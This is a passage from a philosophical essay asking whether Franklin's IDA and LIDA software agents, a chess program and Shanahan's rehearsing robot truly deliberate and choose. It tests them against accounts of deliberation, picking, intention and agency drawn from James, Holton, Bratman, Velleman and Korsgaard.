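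Deliberation also doesn't have to consist of imagining one step after another. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) proposes a form of planning for familiar but changing environments that differs from explicit search, which is slower and reserved for new environments. A definition that required step-by-step simulation would exclude the faster kind of planning for no good reason.

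### Weighing reasons

Philosophers often think deliberation requires more than simulating outcomes, because a deliberating agent must weigh reasons. If it is raining, a commuter has a reason to leave her station by the covered exit. A machine could predict that she would get wet at the uncovered exit, subtract a point from that exit's score and direct her to the covered one, all without treating the rain as a reason.

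It is unclear what "treating it as a reason" adds. Perhaps the agent has to think of the rain *as* a reason, a fact that justifies going south. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* explains how philosophers arrive at this demand. Many believe that agents' ability to deliberate and act on the result is closely connected to their ability to respond to reasons as reasons, and conclude that anyone reasoning about what to do must be looking for a justification. The paper rejects the reply that the abilities are unconnected, because that would leave unexplained why agency matters. It finds more promise in the idea that an agent can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one, although this requires an account of reasons in more basic terms.

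A practical test is whether the agent notices when a reason stops applying. The commuter who treats rain as a reason to go south will stop doing so if she has an umbrella or is on her way to swim in the river, because the rain no longer affects her aims. An agent with a fixed penalty for rain would still count rain against a route in both cases.

### A checklist

Hobbes and the cognitive scientists both require imagined consequences. Bramhall's complaint about the horse adds that there must be more than one option, and the rat experiments show why the result has to depend on the process. Evaluations also have to be open to change while the agent is considering, since otherwise the considering would be pointless. Together with the philosophers' demand, this gives five conditions for a system to deliberate:

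1. It represents several options before acting on any of them.
2. It represents what would follow from them.
3. Its evaluation of an option can change as it considers more.
4. What it does depends on those evaluations.
5. It weighs reasons as reasons.

The first four concern how a system is organised, and someone who can read its code can usually check them. The table applies them to five systems. The last system is a robot controller described in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006).

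| System | Several options | Consequences | Changeable evaluations | Outcome depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Behaviour net alone | Yes | Listed, not simulated | Yes, if activation is an evaluation | Yes |
| Chess search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDA's scenario building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Shanahan's robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat can turn the heating on or off, but it represents only the temperature and does not evaluate either action. The behaviour net is a harder case, because each of its competing behaviours has a list of the facts it would make true. But the net uses those lists only to pass activation along its links. It never constructs the situation a behaviour would produce and evaluates it. Wallach and colleagues quote Sloman's claim that a purely reactive system cannot "explicitly construct representations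 of alternative possible actions" and compare them in advance. On the strictest reading of that claim, the net does not even represent options, since its behaviours are just actions ready to run.

IDA and LIDA ordinarily select actions through consciously mediated selection, in which a broadcast is followed by the behaviour net. The broadcast gives the net better information about the present situation, but not about the consequences of the possible actions, which deliberation requires. Competition for a workspace followed by a broadcast is therefore not enough for deliberation.

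A global workspace isn't necessary either, as chess programs show. A traditional program lists its legal moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side will play its best move. Suppose a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine. Looking one move ahead, the program scores capturing a pawn with its queen at +1. Looking two moves ahead, it finds that the opponent can then take the queen, which lowers the score to −8, so it plays something else. The program meets the first four conditions without a global workspace. It even compares several means to one end, as Bramhall required, so anyone who denies that it deliberates has to say what the word "reason" adds to Bramhall's definition.

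IDA's scenario building is more like this search than like the behaviour net, because a job that looked best can drop down the list once its dates turn out to be unsuitable. The table entry is "mostly" because proposals weaken when they are repeated. This can settle a close contest in the final exchange even though IDA has learned nothing new about either job and has not changed its evaluation of them.

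### A robot that rehearses

Shanahan's controller gives the workspace a larger part in the deliberation. He aimed to combine Baars's theory with the hypothesis that thinking is internally simulated interaction with the world. Almost 40,000 artificial neurons control a simulated wheeled robot standing among a green, a red and a blue cylinder. The robot can roll forwards, rotate left or rotate right, and its camera shows only the cylinder straight ahead.

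Before the run, a training script gives the robot everything it needs to know. The sight of the green cylinder prompts it to rotate right, and more weakly to rotate left. From green, turning right leads to red and turning left leads to blue. Red activates a group of "punish" neurons and blue a group of "reward" neurons. The robot then goes through the following steps, timed in update cycles of about three-quarters of a second:

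1. At cycle 0 the green cylinder comes into view. By cycle 4 rotating right has the highest activation, but a veto holds it back because that activation is still below a threshold.
2. At cycle 7 the workspace broadcasts the image of the green cylinder to areas that store what each action leads to.
3. By cycle 8 the area linked to rotating right has put an image of the red cylinder into the workspace. The robot has not moved.
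4. The red image activates the punish neurons, and the activation of rotating right falls. By cycle 13 rotating left has overtaken it.
5. The robot starts again from the green image, and by cycle 20 an image of the blue cylinder is in the workspace.
6. The blue image activates the reward neurons, which push rotating left above the threshold. The veto ends, and at cycle 23 the robot turns left until it sees the blue cylinder.

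The veto and the rehearsal let the robot act on what it predicts. Without them, it would have turned right at once. If the script had linked red with reward, the same robot in the same place would have turned right. The workspace also contributes, because an imagined cylinder in it has the same effects on the rest of the system as a seen one. The rehearsed image can call up the next prediction, so the robot can look several actions ahead.

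Shanahan puts quotation marks around "conscious", "emotional" and "imagines" when he applies these words to the robot, but not around "deliberation" when he writes that the workspace operates "only in the service of deliberation". The checklist supports him, with some reservations. The robot's backtracking is crude, and Shanahan says it ignores large portions of the possible plans that a conventional planner would search. The robot also never considers two outcomes together. If turning right had led to something moderately good, the reward might have lifted the veto immediately, and the robot would never have considered turning left. Bramhall could object that the robot is not comparing options. Hobbes's answer was that people also consider their options one at a time, and many human decisions do end with the first acceptable option.

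The script is a weaker objection. Shanahan, not the robot, decided that red was bad, but people deliberate about how to avoid pain even though they did not decide to dislike it.

### Can LIDA weigh a reason?

None of the systems in the table was built to handle reasons as such. The best candidate is the account of moral decisions that Wallach, Franklin and Allen developed for LIDA, since moral rules are supposed to affect a decision because of their content. Their account starts from the view that moral decisions use the same mechanisms as other decisions. Most moral decisions take a single cycle, in which the agent's values influence the decision through feelings attached to people, things and actions.

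When the agent does deliberate, it would do so partly by building scenarios. The paper describes an architect who has to put a house on a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. She arranges rooms in her imagination, evaluates each plan on functional, aesthetic and moral grounds, and picks one before anybody cuts down a tree. A LIDA agent would do the same in its working memory. That would satisfy the first four conditions, and the agent would be evaluating plans by several kinds of value rather than the single kind a chess program uses.

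The rest would be argument. In the software-copying case, a supporter answers the charge of stealing by saying that the company owns the program and the worker would use it on company projects. An objector replies that the worker would use it on personal projects too. This looks like what philosophers mean by weighing reasons, because each contribution is about the option and counts for or against it.

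The difficulty is that any objection stops LIDA's timer, whatever its content. "That would be stealing" and "orange juice is too sweet" have the same effect. A supporting point restarts the timer whether or not it answers the objection, and the account includes no step that checks. Objections and supporting points also fade with repetition, as proposals do. Wallach and colleagues expect strong rules to outlast weak proposals and force the agent to find proposals that respect them, as a good reason should. But a rule's influence here depends on its activation, so an agent with a strong craving and a weakly learned rule would end up stealing. The paper accepts something like this when it calls the model "morally neutral".

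Suppose the worker now remembers that the licence allows a second copy at home. For a person, that fact removes the charge of stealing rather than outweighing it, because the copying would no longer be theft. In LIDA, the memory could enter the workspace and support the proposal, while the objector went on objecting until it faded. With experience, the agent could learn a scheme for copying software in just those circumstances, so it can respond to the difference. But the account has no way for one consideration to cancel another within a single deliberation. A designer could presumably add one. The paper leaves room for metacognition, in which the agent would re-examine its own rules and criteria, but the group had not built it.

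This failure is more serious on the demanding view of reasons than on the modest one. If an agent must represent a consideration as a justification, LIDA's objections do not qualify, since they are contents that affect a timer. If the agent need only respond to the consideration in the right way, LIDA partly succeeds, because a rule makes the fact that copying would be stealing count against copying. People, too, often let a point go because they are tired of repeating it. Wallach and colleagues expected critics to say that the agent does not really engage in moral reflection because it lacks autonomy or will in Kant's sense. With the licence example, such critics can make a more specific complaint that engineers could test.

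### Does deliberation need deliberation?

The demanding view faces a regress if it holds that nobody can act for a reason without deliberating first. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. The commuter, for example, stopped to compare the exits because she did not know the station. By the same rule, she must first have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on without end, so she could never have started comparing the exits. A similar regress arises for the view that an agent must recognise a reason as a reason before acting on it, if recognising is also something the agent does for a reason.

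In 2012, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder set out the regress and argued that it can be stopped only if people can think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. These processes produce the steps of deliberation itself. Arpaly and Schroeder say that once one accepts that such processes exist, one can see that they are everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable but occasional tool for doing better in difficult cases.

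Deliberation in LIDA consists of steps that are not themselves deliberation. Its behaviour net selects the scheme for deliberating without deliberating about it, and Wallach and colleagues describe each step that follows as an internal reactive process. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, everyone's deliberation consists of such steps, so a critic can't dismiss LIDA's for that reason alone.

However, their answer helps LIDA less than it might seem to, because the basic processes in people are supposed to respond to reasons already, while an attention codelet that becomes active when it detects a pattern may be responding only to the pattern. The regress argument also separates whether an agent deliberates from whether it acts for a reason, two questions that Franklin tends to treat as one. The commuter on her phone acts for a reason without deliberating. An agent might likewise fail the strictest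 test of deliberation and still select an option for a reason, or it might build and score scenarios without selecting any option for a reason.

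## What counts as a choice

A human detailer might have two jobs that would suit a sailor. She prefers the first because she enjoys arranging cheap moves, but she believes the second would be better for the Navy. She knows she usually gives in to this liking, so she predicts she will offer the first. She has not yet chosen, because she has not settled on a job to offer, and she may still surprise herself by offering the second.

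Her preference is a liking, and people have many likings that they never act on. Her judgement about what is best is a belief about the jobs, which could be false. Her prediction is also a belief, but it rests on evidence about herself. Somebody with IDA's code and inputs could likewise predict which job IDA will offer, without choosing anything.

Selection is much broader than choice. Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group gives a sniff and an eye movement as examples of action selection in its glossary. IDA selects jobs, but it chooses a job only if it selects it for a reason that favours that job.

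### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued in 1977 that people often select things without choosing them. People choose when they select for reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking is a shopper in front of a row of Campbell's soup cans. She thinks picking is everywhere, and that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose instead.

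The shopper has a reason to take the can she takes, because it contains the soup she wants, but she has the same reason to take every other can on the shelf. She therefore chose soup but only picked that particular can. To count as choosing, an agent needs a reason that favours its option over the alternatives.

The traditional example of picking is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because nothing inclines it towards either. Ulatowski, in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, breaks the problem into three conditions. The agent can have only one of the options, it prefers neither to the other, and it would rather have one of them than nothing, which makes starving the worst result. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* argues that an agent can select a bale even though neither is better, and that doing so is reasonable.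 The paper calls such a selection a choice. In the terms used here, the ass would choose to eat and would pick a bale.

In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone describes picking as what happens when reasons fail to single out an option and the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. He distinguishes this from acting on a hunch or a brute desire, and from tossing a coin. A coin toss supplies a reason of a sort, since someone who has agreed to go left on heads has a reason to go left if the coin lands heads. But she had no reason to match heads with left rather than right, so she picked when she matched them.

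The same applies to a program that breaks ties at random or by taking the first option on its list. Its designer may have a good reason for the rule, since it stops the program from stalling, but the rule doesn't provide a reason for the particular option it produces.

People cannot always tell whether they have picked or chosen. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people shown a row of identical objects tended to judge the one on the far right to be the best. In *The Act of Choice*, Holton thinks they probably tended to take the object on the right, then inferred from having taken it that it must be the best. If so, they picked but thought they had chosen. An agent's explanation of its selection is therefore weak evidence that it chose.

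### When nobody objects

According to the philosopher Alfred Mele, deciding to do something is a momentary action of forming an intention to do it, which ends the agent's uncertainty about what to do. Deliberation may precede the decision but is not part of it. Mele also thinks people acquire many intentions without deciding. For example, someone who unlocks her office every morning intends to unlock it, but she was never uncertain about whether to.

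Several jobs are possible offers until IDA's timekeeper marks one, which becomes the only possible offer, and IDA then writes the e-mail. Marking a job therefore plays much of the role of a decision on Mele's account. It is less clear that anything *actively* forms an intention, because the timekeeper only waits for the time to run out.

Some committees work in a similar way. The chair circulates a proposal, and it passes unless a member objects by Friday. If it passes, the committee has decided without a vote, because every member saw the proposal and could have stopped it. Their silence is evidence that they can accept it. If the members who disagreed were ill or tired of objecting, the proposal would still pass, but only by default, because their silence would not be evidence that they could accept it.

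Both kinds of silence occur in IDA, and the timekeeper applies the same rule to each. Sometimes a codelet proposes a job and no other codelet's weights lead it to object or propose something else. The timekeeper's mark then reflects how all the codelets evaluate the job, and it seems fair to call it a decision. At other times, a rival codelet has repeated its proposal until its activation is too low to enter the workspace. It still evaluates the jobs as it did at the start, so its silence shows only that its proposals have faded.

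In James's ideomotor theory, an unopposed idea produces an action by itself. But when a person has to neutralise a conflicting idea, James says she must also expressly consent to the action (in his chapter on the will, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). IDA uses the rule for unopposed ideas even after a long conflict between ideas.

### Choosing without a ranking

Holton distinguishes *deciding that* an action is best, which produces a belief, from *deciding to* do it, which produces an intention. Many accounts of choice have trouble fitting in the second step because, as Vierkant (2017) explains in *Choice in a two systems world*, if choosing is just weighing reasons, there seems to be no room for a further act of choice afterwards. Some philosophers accept this and hold that judging an action best brings the intention with it. Others keep the two steps separate,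 but then, Holton says, the capacity to choose looks like a liability, since it only adds a chance to go against one's own judgement.

Holton replies that people often have no such judgement to go against. Finding the best option takes a lot of thought, and they usually have to act before they can rank the several options that look good. Choice lets them get from deliberation to an intention without a ranking. Holton thinks they still need choice if they settle for an option that is good enough, because being good enough makes an option eligible but is not the reason for choosing it, and several options may be eligible at once.

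Holton denies that this makes choosing the same as picking, because people often have abilities that lead them to good options without any belief about which is best. His examples include firefighters and neonatal nurses. A nurse may call a doctor because she has unconsciously registered a pattern in a baby's skin colour. She does not first conclude that calling is best, although she may conclude it afterwards from the fact that she called.

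IDA fits part of this account well. It has a step that corresponds to "deciding to", because the timekeeper marks jobs separately from the fitness scores and can mark a job that is not at the top of the list. Each codelet also has its own ranking, and the program has no overall ranking that combines them.

People lack an overall ranking of their options because they cannot produce one in time, but IDA could add up its codelets' scores faster than it could complete a single round of proposals. Its programmers would have to decide how much each codelet counts, but they already set every other weight. IDA does not need the capacity Holton describes, so its final exchange looks more like the liability he wanted to avoid.

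The earlier example with two jobs illustrates the liability. Lowering the threshold for entering the workspace changed IDA's offer from job B to job A, although the jobs, the sailor and the weights stayed the same. Since no reason had changed, one might say that IDA was only picking.

IDA's selection was not picking in the strict sense, because IDA is not indifferent between the jobs. Job A is cheaper, and job B lets the sailor arrive on time. A shopper who is indifferent between two cans will take whichever is a penny cheaper. In IDA, by contrast, the reasons affect the result in jumps. With the higher threshold, raising job A's score for cost from 0.90 to 0.91 makes no difference, but raising it to 0.92 gets A's third proposal into the workspace, and IDA then offers job A.

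Suppose IDA offers job B after a close contest because the sailor would arrive on time. That is a good reason for the offer, but only the threshold setting explains why arrival time prevailed over cost. IDA has selected the job for a reason, but which reason prevailed is as arbitrary as which can the shopper takes. If one proposal starts well ahead, the scores determine the offer and the result is not arbitrary in this way. The case for saying that IDA chooses is therefore much stronger when the contest is one-sided.

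### Decisions in a hurry

Human decisions can be arbitrary in much the same way. James noticed that people get impatient with deliberating and want to decide simply to end the tension. When the impulse becomes extreme, he says, they often take whatever course is "most vividly before our minds" at that moment. IDA's shrinking time limits have a similar effect. James adds that in people this impatience is opposed by a dread of doing something irrevocable, which makes them put off deciding, but IDA has no counterpart to that dread.

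Psychologists commonly model quick human decisions as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. People in a hurry lower the threshold, so they answer sooner and make more mistakes. A person might therefore answer the same question differently because her threshold has moved, as IDA does.

Waiting usually helps a person make a choice, because it gives her time to take in more evidence. IDA's codelets repeat their earlier proposals, so another round normally weakens the proposals without adding information. However, *IDA on Will* allows IDA to evaluate further jobs between proposals, in which case it could find a better one during the delay. Hurried people also tend to have a deadline, whereas IDA's time limits shrink whether or not the sailor needs an answer soon. In LIDA, an approaching deadline can also shorten the limits.

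People also take longer to decide when the options are close. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport discusses this in *Buridan's Principle*, which grew out of a problem with arbiters, the circuits that decide which of two signals came first. An arbiter can take a very long time when the signals arrive almost together. Lamport found a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two alternatives. Its formula implied that the time would grow without limit as the alternatives became equal, and the data fitted the formula perfectly. Yet the psychologist drew a curve that stayed finite and never mentioned the discrepancy. IDA avoids such delays because its proposals fade and its time limits shrink, but as a result arbitrary settings decide its closest contests.

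James counted even quite arbitrary outcomes as decisions. He described five types, which differ in what ends deliberation. The names in the table, except "reasonable", paraphrase his descriptions.

| Type of decision | What ends the deliberation | Closest equivalent in IDA or LIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The arguments settle and leave a clear balance for one option | One proposal starts well ahead of the rest |
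| Accident from outside | Something happens to tip the balance when the person is tired of hesitating | An unrelated message takes the workspace just when a rival was about to reply |
| Impulse from within | The person finds herself acting, as if by a spontaneous discharge of the nerves | A rival's activation falls just below the threshold |
| Change of mood | Grief, fear or some inner change alters the importance of everything | A new feeling in LIDA strengthens different options |
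| Effort | The person adds her own effort to one side while keeping both in view | None |

James thinks people usually reach reasonable decisions by seeing that a case belongs to a familiar class and applying a settled principle to it. LIDA's learned rules could serve as such principles. James also says that when an outside accident tips a decision, the opposite accident might have produced the opposite result. The same is true of IDA's close contests, so Franklin can claim James's support for calling their outcomes decisions. That support is limited because James was describing how decisions seem to the person making them and deliberately left their causes for later.

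Decisions by effort are the hardest to find in IDA. In these decisions, the person keeps both options steadily in view and knows what she is giving up, whereas in the other types she loses sight, or nearly loses sight, of the rejected option as she decides. James's examples include sacrificing pleasures for the sake of duty, and choosing between two attractive futures when no principle favours either. In the second case, he says, the effort supplies something "instead of a reason which does a reason's work".

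A programmer could add a codelet that strengthens the weaker option, but this would only add one more activation to the competition. It would match James's description of effort only if effort is a motive like the others, a question he leaves open at this point. Choice also does not require effort on his account. He thinks the great majority of human decisions involve none, and suggests that people overestimate how common effort is because they remember how hard it seemed to decide while they were still deliberating.

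### Weizenbaum's distinction

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. He held that deciding is a kind of calculation and so can be programmed, whereas choosing is the product of judgement. He thought the capacity to choose is what makes someone human. On this view, IDA decides which job to offer but never chooses one. Weizenbaum uses "deciding" in a much weaker sense than Mele, for whom a decision is an act of forming an intention.

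One argument for the distinction is that people can compare things that have no common unit. A sailor can weigh living near her parents against a more interesting job without giving either a number. IDA has to turn moving costs, Navy priorities and arrival dates into scores before it can compare them.

This is a real difference between IDA and the sailor, but her judgement might still be programmable. Her brain may perform a calculation that she is unaware of. Holton's nurse cannot state the rule she uses to recognise a sick baby either, yet a machine could learn to detect the same pattern. Holton also suggests that when people find two options impossible to compare, they may be unable to rank them even if a ranking exists.

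Another argument appeals to experience. Weizenbaum thought that good judgement about human affairs comes from living a human life, with its relationships, losses and risks, which no computer has done. He allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but still thought that people should not give it those tasks. This is a serious argument about which decisions to hand over to machines. But a person from a very different culture might also lack the experience to judge a case well, and she would still be capable of choosing.

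Weizenbaum also imagined tracing an act back through the reasons for it. He thought the explanation would end in "because you told me to" for a machine and "because I chose to" for a person. This contrast is vivid, but in drawing it he assumes what he is supposed to prove, because a defender of IDA will say that a person's reasons can also be traced further back, to her upbringing and genes.

Weizenbaum and Holton agree that people choose when explicit calculation cannot settle what to do. Holton thinks they then rely on an ability that they acquire through practice and often cannot explain. His account gives no reason to think that only humans could have this ability.

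### Does LIDA commit itself?

A decision also has effects after it is made. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions, unlike desires, involve commitment. A desire may influence what someone does, whereas an intention controls it. Intentions also have inertia, meaning that they resist reconsideration. Someone who decides on Monday to take Friday's train can book a hotel and arrange meetings around it. She could not plan this way if she reconsidered every time she saw an advertisement for flights.

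Inertia can also help people resist temptation. According to the abstracts in Holton's *Bibliography*, he builds on Bratman to define weakness of will as revising one's intentions too readily. Temptation tends to change people's judgement about what is best, so someone who sticks to a resolution may seem to be acting against her own beliefs. Holton answers that it can be rational not to reopen the question, in which case her belief never changes.

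*IDA on Will* describes no such inertia. IDA marks a job and then offers it, and nothing in the essay would stop it from reconsidering if a better vacancy appeared before the offer. Repeated proposals do weaken, but only before the timekeeper marks a job, when an agent should still be open to reasons.

*Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*, which Franklin later wrote with Kronsted, Neemeh and another co-author, addresses the gap by adding distal intentions. These are goals that an agent cannot fulfil immediately, such as getting a PhD. When a proposal for such a goal survives deliberation, LIDA can select an internal action called a commitment, which puts a representation of the goal, labelled as committed to, into working memory. The representation must then win the competition for the global workspace, and once LIDA has broadcast it, the agent's memory can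 store it. An agent can also commit without deliberating, for example when it sees an empty refrigerator and settles on going shopping the next morning.

The agent's intention codelets for such a goal fade slowly and gain strength whenever they bring something relevant into the workspace. Events that bring the goal closer also become more attractive to the agent. An aspiring journalist would start to notice chances to write articles, and praise for the articles would make her want to write more.

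Goals of this kind can also rule options out. In one example from the paper, a father gets an e-mail saying that his son's favourite action figure is back in stock. His wish to be a loving parent, which is part of how he sees himself, supports buying it. Then he remembers his intention not to support companies that exploit their workers, and this enters the workspace as an objection. The timer stops, and buying the toy is no longer an option. This is close to what Bratman had in mind, because an earlier decision limits what the father will now consider.

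In other respects, the model makes commitment look more like a strong desire. Kronsted and colleagues say that forming a distal intention once is typically not enough for it to control what the agent does. The agent has to encounter the goal repeatedly until the goal has enough activation to outweigh other considerations. But someone who makes a dental appointment for Thursday normally has to decide only once. Her intention also settles the question, so she does not have to weigh the appointment against everything else she could do on Thursday.

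Nothing in the model closes a question in this way. If a hungry agent on a diet sees a hamburger, its intention to diet can produce an objection, but the objection still has to compete with a craving that hunger has strengthened. The agent can also forget the intention without reconsidering it. LIDA deletes an intention codelet when its activation falls too low, which happens if the codelet goes too long without bringing anything to the workspace.

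## Whether the agent decides or the strongest candidate wins

If LIDA's hungry dieter eats the hamburger, it does so because a craving had more activation than an intention. A critic can describe every result of a workspace competition this way: one candidate was stronger than the rest, and nobody chose it. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Only an agent can make a choice.
2. In a workspace competition, the relative strength of the agent's parts determines the outcome.
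3. If the strength of its parts determines the outcome, the agent itself does not.
4. Therefore a workspace agent makes no choices.

The step from the parts to the agent doesn't always hold, though this is easy to overlook because the step sounds like common sense. In a tug of war, how hard each person pulls determines which team wins, and the winning team has still won. The pulling also determines where the rope ends up, but nobody thinks the two teams together chose the spot. The argument therefore succeeds only if IDA's codelets are like two opposing teams rather than members of the same team.

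### How much does strength decide?

IDA is an agent by Franklin's definition, which even a thermostat meets. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, from representing the environment and having goals to learning and acting without outside control, and they think a robotic vacuum cleaner has enough of them to count as a minor agent. IDA would do well on most of the list but badly on learning. Its scoring of jobs satisfies their criterion for decision-making, which is the capacity to select and start behaviour "on the basis of relative expected value or other criteria". A critic who denies that IDA can choose needs to explain what a richer kind of agent has that IDA lacks.

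The outcome in IDA also depends on hard rules and preconditions, which exclude some options regardless of their activation. In the earlier example with two jobs, activation started from facts about each job, such as the cost of the move. So, except in close contests, "the strongest proposal won" and "that job had more in its favor" describe the same event.

### The agent who goes missing

In 1992 the philosopher David Velleman raised a version of the objection that also applies to people. He criticised the standard causal theory of action, which holds that a person acts when her beliefs and desires cause her behaviour in the right way. He thought these states could cause her behaviour and still not "add up to the agent's being involved" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*).

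*Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Jeff Speaks, 2004) describes two kinds of case behind this view. In one, an addict goes to his dealer because he wants heroin and believes the dealer has some, yet he may be a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. In the other, someone offends a friend because of a wish he does not know he has. The standard theory seems to count both people as acting, although neither seems to be in charge of what he does. IDA's offers can look similar. Codelets propose and object, the timekeeper marks a job, and a complete description of the process need not mention IDA.

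Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that the addict's case lacks identification. People have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move him, whereas a willing addict is happy for it to do so. When a person wants a desire to move her, she identifies with it, and the resulting action is her own in a way that the unwilling addict's trip to his dealer is not.

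Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires wins, and he counted animals and very young children as wantons. IDA would be one too, because its codelets propose jobs but never propose which codelet should win. Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason about how to get what it wants, so on his account IDA might deliberate without having the kind of will that persons have.

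The philosopher Gary Watson pointed out that a person can also fail to identify with a desire about her desires. Adding a further desire in favour of that one doesn't help, because she can fail to identify with it too. Watson explained identification by the person's values instead, but Velleman replied that she can also feel alienated from her values.

Velleman therefore wanted a motive that nobody can step back from, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who questions one of her motives is asking whether it gives her a reason to act, so this desire already motivates her questioning. She could not suppress it and remain an agent. It can also add its force to whichever motive the best reasons support, which is roughly what people imagine an agent doing when her desires conflict.

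This answer is awkward for anyone who cites Velleman against workspace agents, because on his view the agent contributes the strength of one more motive. Programmers could give IDA something comparable, a codelet that adds up the other codelets' scores and raises the activation of the job with the higher total. Job B has the higher total in the earlier example. If the codelet added 0.2 to B's starting activation, B would win at either threshold, whichever job went first.

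Speaks doubts that a single desire can do everything Velleman asks of it. Only a desire to act for the *best* reasons could settle a conflict between two sets of reasons, and an agent can certainly lose that desire, even if she perhaps cannot lose the desire to act for reasons of some kind. The extra codelet has the same weakness. It would settle conflicts, but it can hardly be what makes IDA an agent, because IDA makes offers without it.

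Alfred Mele thinks it is a mistake to look for the agent among the workings of the mind. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do not, so no desire can be the agent. On his view, the agent is the human being, and the addict does take part in going to his dealer, though in a defective way. *Agency and Alienation* also rejects the search, but it attributes the mistake to the standard theory, which Mele defends, and focuses instead on the agent's place in the world.

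Franklin could borrow Mele's answer and say that IDA is the whole program, which corresponds with sailors. However, this answer treats the whole as one agent, which Mele can assume about a human being but Franklin can't assume about a collection of codelets.

### Desires as forces

In a 1999 essay on addiction, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace traces the trouble to the idea that desires are forces that push a person with different strengths and determine what she does. He calls this the hydraulic conception. Wallace objects that it makes her passive towards her own actions, and he holds that people can choose to act against their strongest desires. He thinks a strong desire works through attention. An addict's craving keeps his attention on the pleasures of the drug and makes them look worth having, which interferes with his deliberation without bypassing it.

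Global workspace theory is closer to Wallace's account than the word "competition" suggests. In a LIDA agent, thirst helps the idea of a beer reach the workspace, where other processes can object to it. At that stage, thirst has drawn attention to the idea but has not yet produced an action.

The hydraulic conception fits the later stages better, since an objection must be strong enough to enter the workspace, and a craving may outlast it. It fits consciously mediated selection best, because no process can object there.

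### Combat and constitution

Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) contrasts two models of the soul. On the Combat Model, which she attributes to David Hume in the 2008 reprint, reason and passion are separate sources of motivation that struggle for control. On the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs. An action belongs to the person because it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole, rather than from some force in her.

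Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) gives inclination and reason separate roles. When something looks pleasant, a person's inclination towards it amounts to a proposal to do a certain act for the sake of a certain end. Reason then decides whether to accept the proposal by asking whether the person could will acting in that way, for that end, as a universal law, which is the test in Kant's categorical imperative.

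Korsgaard compares a person to a state to explain why, on this view, reason is not the real person. Suppose a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight of them want majority rule, and two want Solomon to rule alone. The ninety-eight cannot settle this by outvoting the two, because they disagree about whether the majority should rule. Following Kant, she thinks that a people governs itself only when a constitution assigns powers to different offices and nobody, not even the majority, rules directly. A person likewise identifies with her constitution, and she follows reason because her constitution gives reason the office of directing her. If this is right, adding up the codelets' scores would not make IDA's offers any more its own, since majority rule is only one possible procedure and has no special authority.

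IDA does not fit either model neatly. It settles conflicts through an established exchange of proposals and objections. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard thinks that having such a procedure is part of what makes people who share a territory into a state. But IDA has no judge, because its timekeeper, though it has a separate role, does not assess the merits of proposals.

According to Pendlebury (2025), critics of Korsgaard's account complain that she seems to treat a person's desires as alien, brute impulses, unfit to serve even as provisional reasons, though many of them doubt that she means this. The complaint resembles Wallace's. If a desire already presents something as worth having, it does some of the evaluating attributed to reason. One of IDA's proposers may do a little of this evaluating too, since it proposes a job because of how the job scores.

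Her standard is also very high. She holds that to act at all, agents must act on the categorical imperative, and she recognises that this makes it hard to say what a thief is doing. A thief surely chooses to steal, so IDA could fall short of her standard and still choose.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard allows that the strongest desire may in fact win whenever somebody makes a choice, but she argues that people cannot think of it that way while they are deliberating. They have to regard themselves as something over and above their desires that picks which one to act on. A person may treat a desire's strength as a reason to act on it, but this is "different from its simply winning". This view does not require a separate entity inside the person, so it does not support the claim that a competition among parts rules out choice. But because IDA does not regard itself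 as anything, Korsgaard's view does suggest that IDA is missing something.

### When every part can object

A defender of IDA can argue that the broadcast does much of what a constitution does. A proposal in the workspace goes to every codelet, and any codelet equipped to object can try to. If time runs out without an objection, no single part has overpowered the others in private, because the whole system had a chance to stop the proposal.

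Korsgaard's discussion of split brains supports this reply. When surgeons cut the nerves that join the two halves of the brain, the halves can work separately, and in some experiments each seems unaware of what the other is doing. In everyday life they communicate in other ways. For example, if the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too. Korsgaard infers that parts can coordinate by communicating, without a common subject of experience, and that even two people can become a single agent for a shared activity. Broadcasting is a very thorough way of communicating, so the codelets might make up one agent even though none of them is IDA.

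But communication alone is not enough. A fire alarm reaches everyone in a building without making them a single agent. The codelets' responses must also affect what IDA does, and they do, because an objection stops the timekeeper from marking the job.

But a process that receives a proposal cannot necessarily object to it. IDA's programmers wrote the codelets that can object. If none of these checks for signs that a sailor has a sick parent, the proposal to send her overseas will reach every process and none will object on that ground. An objection also has to win its own competition before it can be broadcast. An offer is therefore IDA's own to the extent that objections are broadcast when there are grounds for them.

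### Would a self help?

Franklin grants that IDA "has no self", but he believes his group could add one. He also thinks IDA could become self-conscious and report its "experiences". Whether these changes would mean that IDA itself decides depends on what a self is.

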